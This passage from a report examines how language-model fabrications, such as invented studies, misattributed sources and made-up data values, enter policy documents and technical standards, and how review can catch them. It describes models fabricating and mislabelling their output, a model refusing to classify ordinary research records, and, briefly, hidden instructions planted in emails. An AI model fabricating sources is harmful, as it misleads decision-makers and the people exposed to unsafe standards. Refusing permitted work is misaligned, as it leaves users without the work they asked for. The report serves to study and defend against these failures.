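The first two are fabricated sources, and the next three are closer to misattributed ones. The probable originals of these three did not support HHS's argument. HHS cited one article on how adolescents make decisions about sex, but the likely original was a study of infection rates among adults with several partners. It cited another as evidence that body literacy encourages abstinence, but the likely original was a review of family planning methods. Correcting only the titles and journals would have made the bibliography accurate but left the claims unsupported.

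HHS particularly needed evidence here because, by law, three quarters of the programme's money is for copying approaches that rigorous evaluation has proved effective. Yet HHS wrote in the notice that standards for teaching body literacy were almost entirely absent across the country. If someone did ask a language model for studies, the request was of the kind most likely to produce invented ones, like Linardon and colleagues' requests about little-studied disorders.

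In August 2026, Judge Christopher Cooper wrote that the HHS notices cited studies that appeared not to exist or not to support the claims, which he called "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He suspected that HHS had used AI but did not make a finding that it had. He also objected that HHS had given no explanation or evidence for requiring every programme to teach only abstinence, as The New Republic's *Judge Tells RFK Jr. to Stop Using Fake AI Studies* reports.

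Cooper's *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) grants the request in part and stops HHS from applying the policy until his final ruling. The case was still open in mid-September, according to Georgetown Law's list of filings.

### Acknowledged AI use

In other cases, the organisation responsible has acknowledged using AI. Two of these, both widely reported, involved the consulting firm Deloitte.

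In 2025, Australia's employment department accepted and published a review by Deloitte of the system that penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, then noticed that the review cited nonexistent works and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte supplied a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a tool based on GPT-4o, and repaid the last instalment of its fee of about A$440,000, though accounts differ on the size of that instalment. The department said that the recommendations had not changed.

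The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for a plan to staff its health service. *The Independent*, a local news outlet, reported that the plan cited research that did not exist. Deloitte said it had used AI for a small number of citations but not to write the plan, and it stood by the recommendations.

If a recommendation stays the same after its references are removed, either other evidence supported it or the references played no part in reaching it. A committee can guard against the second possibility by recording which requirement each source supports. If a source turns out to be false, the committee can then use the record to find what it has to reconsider.

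Two further cases involve bodies whose documents are closer to standards. According to press reports, German researchers found footnote links that did not work in threat reports by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and the agency acknowledged using AI for minor editing. In 2026, South Africa's government withdrew a draft national AI policy that it had released for public comment, because journalists had found nonexistent articles in its references. The minister responsible said that unchecked AI output was the most plausible explanation, but that statement does not confirm the cause.

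In nearly all of these cases, outsiders such as reporters, academics and an opposing lawyer found the false references after the document had passed internal review. They all had a reason to look up the footnotes. Outsiders are unlikely to check the references in a standard on cutting machines.

### Standards and guidelines themselves

None of these studies or cases includes a confirmed example of a published consensus standard or clinical guideline citing a source that a language model invented. Topaz has warned that guideline authors may be relying on evidence that doesn't exist, but his audit did not trace a fabricated reference into a guideline.

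This is weak evidence that standards are free of fabricated references. The audit covered articles in a medical archive, which does not hold ISO or IEC standards, and Besançon and colleagues searched guidelines only for retracted work. Many technical standards are sold, so fewer outsiders can check their bibliographies. Standards also take years to write, and fabricated references became much more common only in mid-2024, so many of the standards whose committees were reading papers from that period are probably still drafts.

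## What the review of a draft standard checks and what it misses

The drafts that committees are working on now still have to go through review, where many more people will read them. Those reviewers could catch an invented study or a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support, but only if some of them also read the papers the draft relies on.

### The stages of an ISO or IEC standard

National Bodies, each representing one country, vote on ISO and IEC standards. In each committee, some are P-members, which take an active part, and others are O-members, which observe. Under the 2026 ISO/IEC rules, a new standard begins with a proposal, on which P-members normally have 12 weeks to vote. The proposal needs support from two-thirds of those voting, and at least four of them (five in larger committees) must nominate experts. The text then goes through up to four drafts.

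| Draft | Who reads it | For how long | What they may comment on | What it needs to move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working draft | The project leader and the nominated experts | No fixed period | Anything in the text | Consensus in the group, without a vote |
| Committee draft | P-members and O-members of the committee | 8 weeks, or up to 16 | Anything pertinent, above all the technical content | Consensus of the P-members in the chair's judgement; in case of doubt, two-thirds of those voting may be enough |
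| Enquiry draft | All National Bodies | 12 weeks | Editorial and technical points; a vote against needs technical reasons | Two-thirds of P-member votes in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Final draft | All National Bodies | 6 weeks | The same, but the committee can no longer make technical changes | The same as for the enquiry draft |

Some standards skip stages. The chair can skip the committee draft if the experts already agree, and an enquiry draft that passes without technical changes goes straight to publication. When both happen, National Bodies vote on the text only once.

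A draft can also pass despite a correct objection. Suppose 24 National Bodies, 20 of them P-members, vote on the enquiry draft for the cutting-machine guard. Six P-members vote against it because one of them has discovered that the main study of hand speed doesn't exist. The other 14 P-members and the four other National Bodies vote in favour. The draft passes because 70% of the P-members approve it and exactly a quarter of all the votes are negative. The committee still has to respond to every comment and make every attempt to resolve the negative votes, so the six have a good chance of getting the clause changed.

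They would have much less chance if they discovered the same thing at the final draft. If that draft passes, the ISO or IEC office files their comments for the next review of the standard. Staff may still correct obvious editorial errors but may not make technical changes. Removing a bibliography entry might count as editorial, but changing the 450 mm distance would certainly be technical. The standard could therefore still contain that distance after staff had removed the invented study it came from.

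The office cancels any project that hasn't reached the approval stage within 36 months, though it allows one extension of up to 12 months. A committee that finds a problem late therefore has little time to redo its evidence review.

### Whether anyone has to open the sources

The ISO/IEC clause on developing standards doesn't require anyone to open a cited source at any of these stages. It calls for National Bodies to study the text of committee drafts carefully, and it mentions scientific journal articles only as material that may be under copyright.

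Other matters do get compulsory checks, but none of these would catch an invented study of hand speed. Anyone who helps to prepare a standard must report relevant patents they know of. ISO and IEC normally can't publish the standard until the patent holders have said whether they will license them. The enquiry draft must come with a declaration on gender-responsive standards, and the office sends back any draft that breaks the drafting rules.

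A committee can still check its evidence voluntarily, and a National Body that asks to see a study is entitled to a response. The rules also allow for interlaboratory testing, in which several laboratories try the same method, by not counting the time it takes towards a project's deadline. Such tests can reveal that a method for measuring a blade's stopping time gives inconsistent results, but not that someone copied the hand speed from the wrong row of a table.

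### Clinical guidelines and internet standards

Clinical guideline panels that start from a systematic review have an advantage, because reviewers have opened every included study before the panel meets. But panel members usually work from the reviewers' tables and grades, so an extraction error can mislead them too. Studies that a guideline cites only as background may not be read as carefully, and Besançon and colleagues found that some guidelines cite retracted papers.

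The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the technical standards for the internet, lets anyone take part. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a proposed update of the IETF's rules, describes the process. The update was out for the working group's final comments in July 2026, according to the IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)* page. Authors post their drafts publicly, and participants discuss them at open meetings and on public mailing lists. A steering group then decides whether to approve them. The participants don't vote. Nottingham reminds them in *Artificial Intelligence in Standards Participation*, a talk at the IETF's 2026 meeting in Vienna, that the chair of a working group declares when it has reached consensus.

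The IETF approves specifications at two levels. A "Proposed Standard" needs significant community review but usually no working software. An "Internet Standard" needs significant implementation and successful use, which test the text in a way that reading can't. If two programmers follow the specification independently and their programs can't exchange messages, the text or one of the programs is wrong, regardless of what sources the specification cites.

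Building working software doesn't test every kind of claim, though. If a specification required programs to give up on a connection after ten seconds because of an invented study of how long people will wait, the programs would still work. Similarly, a manufacturer can build a machine with the blade 450 mm from the guard without learning whether that is far enough.

### How an error gets through

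Reviewers of the guard standard could miss a wrong hand speed in a model's evidence summary for several reasons. These explanations rest partly on evidence and partly on inference.

| How the error gets through | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers comment on requirements more than on evidence | ISO/IEC rules direct comments to the text and don't mention checking sources | That reviewers raise fewer points about evidence |
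| Each reviewer assumes that another has checked | Deloitte's reports, South Africa's draft AI policy and ENISA's threat reports all came out with bad references or links | That people left the checking to one another, instead of checking and missing the errors |
| A summary replaces the papers | Models' summaries often broaden the findings; Nottingham says that IETF participants' understanding of proposals increasingly comes through language models | That committee members vote without having read the papers |
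| The sources are behind paywalls | Many journals charge for access | That members read only the abstract or nothing |
| The clause stays after its reference has gone | The US commission on children's health replaced five invented references with different works and kept its claims | That the same happens in standards |

The first inference follows from what the reviewers have at stake. If a draft raises the minimum distance by 100 mm, a manufacturer may have to redesign a machine, while another entry in the bibliography costs it nothing. Reviewers may also have little evidence to comment on, since Armstrong and colleagues found little information about methods in the published ISO standards they examined.

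The second inference gets more plausible as the number of readers grows. If 24 countries are reviewing a draft, each can reasonably suppose that one of the others employs an expert on hand speed. Later readers also have less information. The experts in the working group may have discussed the model's summary and some of the papers, but the rules require the committee to circulate only the draft and the comments on it, not the evidence.

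A requirement can easily stay in a standard after its supporting reference is removed, because drafters don't have to cite the bibliography entry that supports it. If an editor deletes an invented study from the bibliography, the clause "The guard shall be at least 450 mm from the blade" does not change.

### How often people catch errors in AI output

Even reviewers who look at the evidence may miss errors. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a test in which experts rated teaching videos and saw three AI agents' judgements of the same videos. The researchers planted errors in some of these judgements and asked the experts how far they agreed with each one. Agreement averaged 2.73 for planted errors and 3.85 for correct judgements. If a score of 2 or less counts as a catch, the experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct judgements. They caught 51% of the false positives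 but only 40% of the false negatives, which fits the general pattern that omissions are harder to notice than additions.

The experts revised their own ratings in 21% of 312 cases with a planted error and 17% of 960 cases without one. *EduPanel* takes this as a sign that people often recognise a bad output without acting on it. Revisions could also be rare because experts whose first ratings were right had no reason to change them when the AI disagreed.

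Rating videos is a long way from checking a hand speed, but the figures give an idea of what review can achieve. If one reviewer misses 56% of errors, the chance that five independent reviewers all miss a given error is

0.56⁵ ≈ 5.5%

This is reassuring only if all five reviewers check. If four of them leave it to the fifth, the chance of missing the error is 56% again. Reviewers with the same training are also likely to find the same errors plausible, so their misses aren't independent. False alarms add to the work. In an extraction table with 800 values, 16 of them wrong, a reviewer with these rates would catch seven errors and question 78 correct values.

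Experiments on automated advice show that expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong advice. In an experiment that Thomas Dratsch and co-authors published in 2023, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

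*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) compares the designs of other experiments on reliance. In one, by Kaate and colleagues, an AI-generated customer made up an answer to a question that the data couldn't settle, and the researchers checked whether users adopted it. In another, a field experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants worked on a business problem chosen because GPT-4 was likely to get it wrong. Those who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it. That experiment dates from 2023, and a current model might well solve the problem. But users of a better model will see it fail less often, which could make them less careful.

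Polished writing is a poor guide to accuracy. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), reviewers who compared summaries by people and by models treated an absence of mistakes as a sign that a model had written the text. They associated people with mostly superficial mistakes, such as writing "inhalation of 100%" without "oxygen". The models, by contrast, sometimes wrongly described their output as a systematic review. That label could seriously mislead committee members, who might assume that somebody had searched for all the studies and appraised them.

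*Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of how people come to tolerate plausible errors, reports that verification was a substantial burden on its own evaluators and probably made their judgements drift. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes an experiment on exercises that make readers stop and think. People saw an AI-generated plan and draft with a planted error, such as a missing step, and rated how ready the work was before and after doing one of the exercises. A standards body could use the same design to find out what its own reviewers miss.

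### Checking ten references

A committee without time to check every reference might check ten at random. Suppose the draft has 67 references and six of them are false. The first one picked is genuine with probability 61/67. If it is, 60 of the remaining 66 are genuine, and so on. The chance that all ten are genuine is

(61/67) × (60/66) × … × (52/58) ≈ 36%

so the check would miss the problem more than a third of the time. With 26 false references among 492, it would miss all of them about 58% of the time:

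(466/492) × (465/491) × … × (457/483) ≈ 58%

The list of 492 references contains more false ones than the list of 67, but they make up a smaller share of it (5% instead of 9%). To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the committee would have to check 53 of the 492 references or 26 of the 67. If the shorter list had only one false reference, a check of ten would miss it 85% of the time.

These figures assume that the checker recognises any false reference they check. They give the chance of finding at least one false reference. Finding one should prompt a full check, but it won't identify the others.

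A full check would find all six, but it couldn't find an unsupported inference. Two versions of the guard standard could cite the same 67 genuine papers, all on adults. One version sets the distance at 450 mm for machines that only adults use. The other sets the same distance for machines in school workshops, where some users are 12 years old and may reach differently. Checking whether the papers exist gives 67 out of 67 for both versions, so it can't distinguish the supported requirement from the unsupported one. The committee has to compare what each version requires with what the papers measured.

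### What rival experts can catch

Journal articles typically go to two or three reviewers, who have little at stake. A draft standard goes to experts from many countries and competing companies, some of whom will lose money if it passes. This gives them a reason to look for weaknesses, and they may well catch errors that a journal's reviewers missed.

Under ISO/IEC rules, people who object to a draft have a right to be heard and can appeal. The rules define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from an important part of the interests concerned. Objectors have no veto, because the committee's leaders decide whether the opposition counts as sustained and can proceed without resolving it.

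Consensus review is probably better at catching errors that make a standard too strict than errors that make it too lax, unless unions, safety inspectors or insurers take part. If a mistake in the hand speed raised the distance from 450 to 600 mm, manufacturers would have to build bulkier machines, and somebody would soon ask to see the study. If it lowered the distance to 300 mm, their machines would be smaller and cheaper, and the people at risk would be operators, who may have nobody on the committee.

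The dispute over ISO 11228-3 supports both sides. Rival experts did find gaps in the evidence for the OCRA method, but they published their criticism 11 years after the standard came out. A firmer answer would require a trial that planted errors in drafts, then sent some drafts to a standards committee and others to journal reviewers.

### The IETF debate over machine-written contributions

Rival experts can help only if they have time to read, and in 2026 some IETF participants began to complain that contributions written with language models were taking up that time. In February, Nick Hilliard called the contributions "AI slop", slang for low-quality machine-made text, in the subject line of a message to the main discussion list. He asked whether the IETF had any general guidelines on using the models constructively. Levine (2026) replied that he thought there were none.

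Three days later, Hilliard (2026) described a problem he thought might be bigger than machine-written drafts. People were telling a model to read a draft, identify three substantial problems and write a paragraph about each, then pasting the result into an email. Some of these comments may be correct, but people request three problems whether or not the draft has any, so a sound draft is likely to receive three objections too.

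Snijders (2026) complained that working groups were receiving AI-generated reviews of AI-generated drafts, and that sending such text takes far less effort than reading it. For example, if a model writes an email in one minute and 100 subscribers each spend three minutes on it, the group loses five hours.

Rob Wilton, whom Snijders was answering, took the opposite view. He had recently submitted a guidelines document written mostly by a model. He had reviewed and improved it, told his reviewers how he had produced it, and thought it was probably much better than his own first attempt would have been. He expected people who sent rubbish to quickly lose the respect of their peers, but Snijders replied that they faced no consequences.

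They also discussed whether authors should have to disclose their use of AI. Levine expected those with the worst drafts to lie, either because their English was too poor to understand the rule or because their employers paid a bonus for publishing a standard. Carpenter (2026) saw no harm in asking and suggested two questions for anyone submitting a draft: whether they had used AI, and whether they had personally verified its output. The second question is more useful to a reviewer, since a draft can be sound or bad whether or not AI was used.

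The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the web, had similar complaints. Kolarik (2026) told one of its groups that LLM-generated responses seemed to be flooding the mailing list. The W3C Advisory Board's *Use of Large Language Models in Standards Work* (2026) warns that the models' text may contain falsehoods that are hard to spot. It also warns of "second-hand burdening", in which automated writing leaves other people with more to read. But it says that models can help experts write tests and find gaps in a standard.

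These are participants' own accounts, and none of them reported how many messages were machine-written or measured the time spent on them. The complaints are still useful evidence because they come from experienced people in two organisations and describe the same imbalance. Nottingham suggests this imbalance arises because writing a draft used to take enough work to show serious interest, and a model removes most of that work. He thinks the IETF's openness may have become a vulnerability, although he also lists benefits of models, such as translation and help catching up on a discussion.

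Some readers have responded by ignoring messages that look machine-written. *Dealing with LLMs in IETF Discussions* (Farrell and Feng, 2026) presents two opposing views. Farrell says that when he can't tell whether he is talking to the sender or to a program, the only rational course is to treat the message as spam. He adds that this won't work if such messages become common or harder to recognise. Feng, who is not a native English speaker, forms his position first, has a model draft the email in English, and checks that it matches what he meant.

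Anyone following Farrell's rule would delete Feng's email even if it pointed out that a cited study did not exist. Manu Sporny, a W3C participant whom Kolarik quotes, makes an exception for messages that endanger the group's work, but he has to read a message to know whether the exception applies.

Comments on ISO and IEC drafts come mainly through National Bodies, which can remove the worst ones before they reach the committee. But the committee has to respond to every comment it receives. If a National Body passes on 40 plausible comments that a model wrote about the guard standard, the experts will have less time to find out where the hand speed came from.

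## Rules and checks that limit the damage

The procedures for ISO and IEC standards don't require anyone to open a cited source, but the two organisations do advise their committees on AI. They published version 2.0 of their *Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) for IEC and ISO technical committees* in 2026. ANSI, the US standards institute, reported this on 29 June in *ISO and IEC Publish Updated Guidance on the Use of AI* (2026).

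### What ISO and IEC allow

The guidance sorts AI tools by who provides them. Individual tools are ones members get for themselves, whether free, open source or subscription-based. National member tools come from a country's standards body, which must check that the supplier handles confidential material securely and won't train models on what users enter. ISO/IEC tools come from the two organisations' central offices.

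| Use | Individual tools | National member tools | ISO/IEC tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording, translating or transcribing committee meetings | No | Yes | Yes |
| Brainstorming and research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drafting emails | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Editing the draft text of a standard | No | Maybe | Yes |
| Making or editing charts of research data in a draft | No | Maybe | Yes |
| Translating a draft to help people understand it | No | Maybe | Yes |

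"Maybe" means the answer depends on trials still running and on later decisions. The list is only illustrative, and it has no rows for screening studies, extracting data or combining results. Presumably these tasks count as research.

A member of the guard committee may therefore ask a free chatbot how fast people reach, but may not ask it to correct the grammar of the clause that uses the answer. This rule protects confidentiality, because pasting a draft into a chatbot gives it to an outside company and can't be undone. But a wrong hand speed matters far more to the machine's operator than a leaked draft.

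### Licences and evidence

The guidance protects confidentiality and copyright more closely than evidence. It bars specific actions, such as entering personal data or confidential information into unlicensed tools. But it tells members who use AI for research only to "check the sources and underlying materials", without specifying who should do this, how thoroughly, or whether to keep a record. It also tells them to verify generative AI output, but the wording covers only tools from the central offices or national members. Transparency is one of its five principles, but the guidance does not require members to tell their committee that they used AI.

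A licence also does not affect accuracy. The same model can take the average speed from the wrong row whether a member or a standards body pays for it.

One of the copyright rules could make errors more likely. The English text forbids members to feed "any IEC and/or copyrighted work" into unlicensed tools. Read literally, this includes most journal articles, so a member with a private subscription could ask a model about hand speed but couldn't give it the paper. The model would have to answer from its training data or a web search. The Japanese Standards Association, which translated the guidance, thinks the word "ISO" is missing before "copyrighted". If so, the rule covers only the two organisations' own documents, though a journal's terms may still forbid uploading its articles.

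Two other rules protect the evidence indirectly. Members may not let AI replace them in decisions, and they may not put AI-generated text into a standard unless an approved tool produced it. Neither rule prevents a member from reading a number in a chatbot's answer and typing it into the draft.

Version 1.1, which IEC (2024) issued for its own committees, divided tools into those licensed by the IEC's central office and all others. The new version adds the table of uses and a category for national members' tools. It also adds the words "and other publications" to the sentence about checking sources but leaves the rest of that sentence unchanged, although fabricated references became far more common between the two versions.

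### Rules for people who write reviews

Organisations that produce systematic reviews have stricter rules on evidence. Many of these rules come from RAISE (Responsible AI use in Evidence Synthesis), a set of recommendations for reviewers, toolmakers and publishers. Thomas and Hair report in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)* that the project began with a survey that drew 164 responses, and that the first version went online in September 2024 and grew to three papers in 2025. More than 30 people from different organisations joined the original team.

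Four major producers of reviews support RAISE: Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration (social policy), JBI (health care) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Their joint *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) allows review authors to use AI if they can show that it won't make the review less rigorous. Review authors remain responsible for the result and must report any use of AI that makes or suggests a judgement, such as deciding which studies qualify, extracting data, appraising bias, combining results or grading certainty. They generally don't have to report using AI to correct spelling and grammar.

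Cochrane's priorities are almost the reverse of those of ISO and IEC, which restrict the use of models for language editing but not for research. Both approaches make sense, since Cochrane produces reviews while ISO and IEC sell the text of their standards. A committee that uses a model to review evidence for a standard needs both kinds of rule.

The third RAISE paper rates types of tool, and Flemyng explains in *Right tool, right job* that every tool based on a language model is currently rated "proceed with mitigations". Reviewers must either verify the output, which means having a person check it, or validate the tool by testing it on part of their own review before relying on it for the rest. Thomas and Hair say that drafting text and translating a search for another database need verification, while screening, extraction and appraisal need validation.

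Reviewers validating a tool have to decide what performance is acceptable, and there is no agreement on this. CESAR, a study that will test tools in about 15 updates of Cochrane reviews, has set its thresholds in advance. The study will drop a screening tool whose sensitivity falls below 80%, or whose 95% confidence interval has an upper limit below 95%. For example, a tool that keeps 18 of 20 relevant records and one that keeps 180 of 200 both have a sensitivity of 90%. CESAR would keep the first because, with so few records, its interval extends above 95%, but would drop the second because its interval ends at about 94%.

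For data extraction, CESAR will drop a tool if more than 3% of its output has major errors. The UK Health Security Agency's system, with 21%, would have failed. A tool that passes with 3% would still make 24 major errors in a table of 800 values, so the most important values still need checking.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments for the health service in England, sets out rules for companies and others who send it evidence in *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting*. They should use AI only where it has demonstrable value, declare that they used it, explain why they chose it and describe what people contributed. NICE considers it higher-risk to use AI to estimate how treatments compare, because these estimates are causal claims that can strongly influence a decision. Anyone who does so should vary the assumptions,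 try other suitable methods and compare the results with existing clinical evidence.

Neither the ISO/IEC guidance nor the joint position singles out causal claims in this way. For the guard study, NICE's approach would mean recalculating the injury rates with different confounders and comparing the result with other studies of guards. NICE last reviewed the statement in August 2024. According to a later report from its HTA Lab, principles for generative AI will be added to the statement.

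### The IETF draft

Farrell and Feng's document on language models in IETF discussions is an individual draft, which anyone may post. The IETF has not adopted it as policy, and Farrell doesn't expect it ever to become an official IETF publication. The draft expires in February 2027. It covers emails, slides and online comments but not the text of specifications, so it would not apply to an invented study cited in a specification.

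The draft mainly recommends that the IETF write guidelines. It also reports that some other participants responded to the idea by saying that a ban wouldn't work and that newcomers wouldn't know about a policy. One suggested publishing instructions that participants could give to their own AI tools, such as to double-check claims before posting them.

Farrell and Feng also describe how someone could hide instructions in an email so that people don't see them but a model reads them and may follow them. NICE warns of such attacks too. A paper with hidden text could presumably mislead a model that is summarising it for a committee, and checking the paper's title and authors wouldn't reveal the hidden text.

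### What each check can find

Most of these rules leave the user to decide how to check. The table compares four methods on the five kinds of error described earlier.

| Check | Fabricated source | Misattributed source | Wrong extracted value | Unsupported inference | Omitted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching references to databases | Usually | Wrong details only | No | No | No |
| Finding the exact supporting passage | Yes | Yes | Often | Rarely | No |
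| Comparing several models | Often | Sometimes | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Independent extraction by a person | Yes | Usually | Usually | Rarely | No |

### Matching references to databases

Reference-checking software can search databases for each title and also compare the references with a list of retracted papers. That comparison would have alerted the panels whose guidelines cited studies that journals had retracted years before.

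A warning that a reference may be false is more trustworthy when many references in the list are false. Xu and colleagues checked some of their software's rejections by hand and found nearly all of them correct. When researchers checked suspicious references in computing education papers, they confirmed only a few as fabricated. This was partly because their criteria were strict, but the lists also differed. Language models had written the references in Xu's test, and about half were invalid, whereas most references in published papers are real.

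Suppose the software flags every fabricated reference and, by mistake, 2% of the genuine ones. If a model lists 100 references and 50 are fabricated, the software flags those 50 and one genuine reference, so 98% of its warnings are right. If a committee's bibliography has one fabricated reference among 100, the software flags it and about two genuine ones, so only about a third of its warnings are right. Standards also cite test reports, government documents and other standards, which research databases often don't list. A person therefore has to look for each flagged work before anyone deletes the reference.

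### Finding the supporting passage

A reviewer can ask the model to copy the exact words or table entry behind each claim, then search for them in the paper. If they aren't there, the reviewer knows something is wrong.

The evidence for this check is indirect. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a narrative review by Gong, Bang and Shin (2026), describes a study in which a model fabricated 5.2% of outcome values instead of reporting them as missing. A fabricated value usually has no supporting passage, so asking for the passage should expose many of these. The reviewer should search the original document, not only the text that the software extracted from it. Gong and colleagues also report that GPT-4's extraction was 68.8% accurate when a program converted the PDF files to text and 100% accurate when people selected the text.

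A model can quote a source accurately and still support the wrong claim, for example by copying a figure from the wrong row of a table. It should therefore also quote the row and column headings, the unit, and the sentence that describes the participants.

### Agreement between models

Suppose two models each get 5% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on

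0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

of the questions, or 25 in 10,000. That would make agreement a very strong check. But models learn from much of the same text, and an abstract that misleads one may well mislead another. If 3% of abstracts mislead every model and each model also errs at random on 2% of the rest, each still has an error rate of about 5%. Both are now wrong on about 3% of the questions, which is 12 times as often.

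In *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*, Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle (2026) tested GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet, all now outdated, on screening records for a review. They accepted a decision only when all three models agreed and left the other records to people.

The researchers had already agreed among themselves on 471 of the records. The models were unanimous on 402 of these and wrong on five (1.2%), keeping four irrelevant records and rejecting one of the 50 relevant ones. This error rate is probably a little too low, because the researchers had revised the prompt 22 times on the same 471 records. On 1,647 unanimous decisions about other records, a single reviewer disagreed with 41 (2.5%). Only one of the 41 was a relevant record that the models had rejected.

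Hilkenmeier and colleagues also applied their method to data from earlier studies, with worse results in two cases. In a set of 132 records, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama agreed on 75, but about 14 of these unanimous decisions (19%) were wrong. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this. At least two of the three models were wrong on 28% of the 132 records. For three equally accurate models with independent errors, each with error rate p, that share would be

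3p² − 2p³ = 0.28

which gives p ≈ 0.35. All three would then be wrong together on 0.35³ ≈ 4% of the records, or about six. The actual number was more than twice that. Two of the models were from OpenAI, which may have made shared errors more likely, and Hilkenmeier and colleagues recommend using models from different developers.

All the unanimous errors in that set were irrelevant records that the models kept, which adds to the reviewers' work but loses no evidence. In the other set, the models made the more harmful mistake of rejecting 15% of the relevant records on which they agreed.

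The researchers' safeguard would have caught only one of these two failures. They advise reviewers to test the method on a sample and stop if chance-corrected agreement with people is below 0.8 or the F1 score is below 0.9. The set with too many irrelevant records fails this test, but the set with the lost studies passes, with agreement of 0.89 and an F1 score of 0.92. A committee that uses this method should therefore set a separate limit on missed studies, as CESAR does.

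The method saves a lot of reading. Hilkenmeier and colleagues count 1,458 human decisions, compared with 5,028 if two people had screened all 2,514 records. Their count assumes that two people read the 471 sample records, but three did, which would make it 1,929. Running the models on the remaining records took several hours and cost about $100. Gemini refused to classify 15 records that contained words like "incest". A committee working on poisons or weapons could have the same problem, and a person should screen any record that a model refuses to classify.

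Agreement between models helps with data extraction too. Gong and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus extracted the same data. Where they agreed, 94% of the values were correct, and the hallucination rate fell from about 2.5% to 0.25%. If each model had hallucinated 2.5% of the time independently, both would have hallucinated on about 0.06% of the values, so they seem to have shared some errors here too. At 94% accuracy, a table of 800 agreed values would still contain 48 errors.

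Asking one model the same question repeatedly is a weaker check, because the model is likely to repeat its errors, as Claude did in Rovai's test.

### Independent extraction by a person

Having people check the output seems to work best, though the evidence is mixed. In *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a review of 44 studies, Basu and Huynh (2026) report that human checking reduced hallucinations by 85–95%, compared with 30–50% for retrieval. However, only seven of the studies involved human checking, and only 11 were of high quality. The studies also measured hallucinations in such different ways that Basu and Huynh did not pool the results. They also note that human checking is hard to do on a large scale.

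Those percentages are much higher than the 44% of planted errors that experts caught in AI judgements of teaching videos. The difference may depend on whether checkers can compare the output with a source and whether they form their own view first. A person who sees the model's figure before opening the paper may just look for confirmation, much as wrong suggestions swayed radiologists. It is safer for the person to extract the value without seeing the model's answer, and for someone to compare the two afterwards.

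The committee doesn't have to do this for everything. Of the 20 items it extracts from each hand-speed study, only the speed and its standard error go into the pooled result. With 40 studies, that makes 80 values out of 800. A mistake in the other items can still matter, particularly in the description of who took part, but it won't change the pooled result.

A committee can also reduce missed studies by having a person and a model both screen the abstracts, then keeping every record that either one keeps. Flemyng and colleagues cite an estimate that one person screening abstracts alone misses 13% of relevant studies. The median for models in Clark and colleagues' review was 10%. At those rates, the committee would miss 1.3% of relevant studies if the errors were independent. The true figure would be higher, since an unclear abstract can cause both to miss the same study. The committee would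 also have more irrelevant papers to read.

Checking a model's work can still be quicker than doing the work without one. Gong and colleagues report that having experts verify a model's bias appraisals cut the time by more than 90%, with accuracy similar to the usual method's.

### Disclosure and records

Disclosure can help reviewers decide where to look for errors, but it doesn't correct them. Under the joint position, authors should report the tool's name and version, the date, what they used it for, why they think it is suitable, its limitations and any financial interest they have in it. For the guard standard, a useful statement might be: "A language model extracted data from 40 papers in March 2026. Two members extracted all speeds and standard errors independently and corrected three." A National Body can see from this that nobody has checked the other columns, whereas it would learn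 almost nothing from "AI was used in preparing this document."

It is not clear how well disclosure works. Deloitte disclosed its use of GPT-4o in the Australian review only after an academic found the false references. One participant in the IETF discussion thought that declarations of AI use could become so common that they are no longer useful, like cookie banners. A statement that names the unchecked values is harder to ignore, but it still depends on people reporting honestly what they did not check.

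A record of prompts and sources helps people investigate a suspected error. Flemyng and colleagues want reviewers to publish their prompts and the model's output where practical. Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, advise reviewers choosing a tool to ask whether it records the model version and prompts. The same prompt can produce a different answer the next day, and developers withdraw old models, so the committee should also keep the output, the passages it was based on and a list of which requirement depends on which source.

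If a member explained only in discussion why the committee chose 1.8 metres per second, the minutes should include that explanation. ISO and IEC advise secretaries to destroy meeting recordings, preferably as soon as the committee has approved the minutes, so the explanation may otherwise be lost.

### Four questions about one requirement

A checker can combine several of these methods by asking four questions about a requirement that rests on research. Suppose the draft contains the clause "The guard shall be at least 450 mm from the blade" and a note that an operator cannot reach the moving blade at this distance. The committee cites one study of hand speed.

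| Question | What the checker does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Opens the paper on the journal's website, compares the title, authors and year, and looks for a retraction notice | Yes |
| Does it say this? | Finds 1.8 metres per second in the results and reads the row, column and unit | Yes, 95 in 100 participants stayed below this speed |
| Does the conclusion follow? | Repeats the calculation and compares the result with the wording of the draft | The distance follows, but the note goes too far |
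| Does it apply here? | Compares the people and task in the study with those the standard covers | Not established: the participants were students sitting at a desk |

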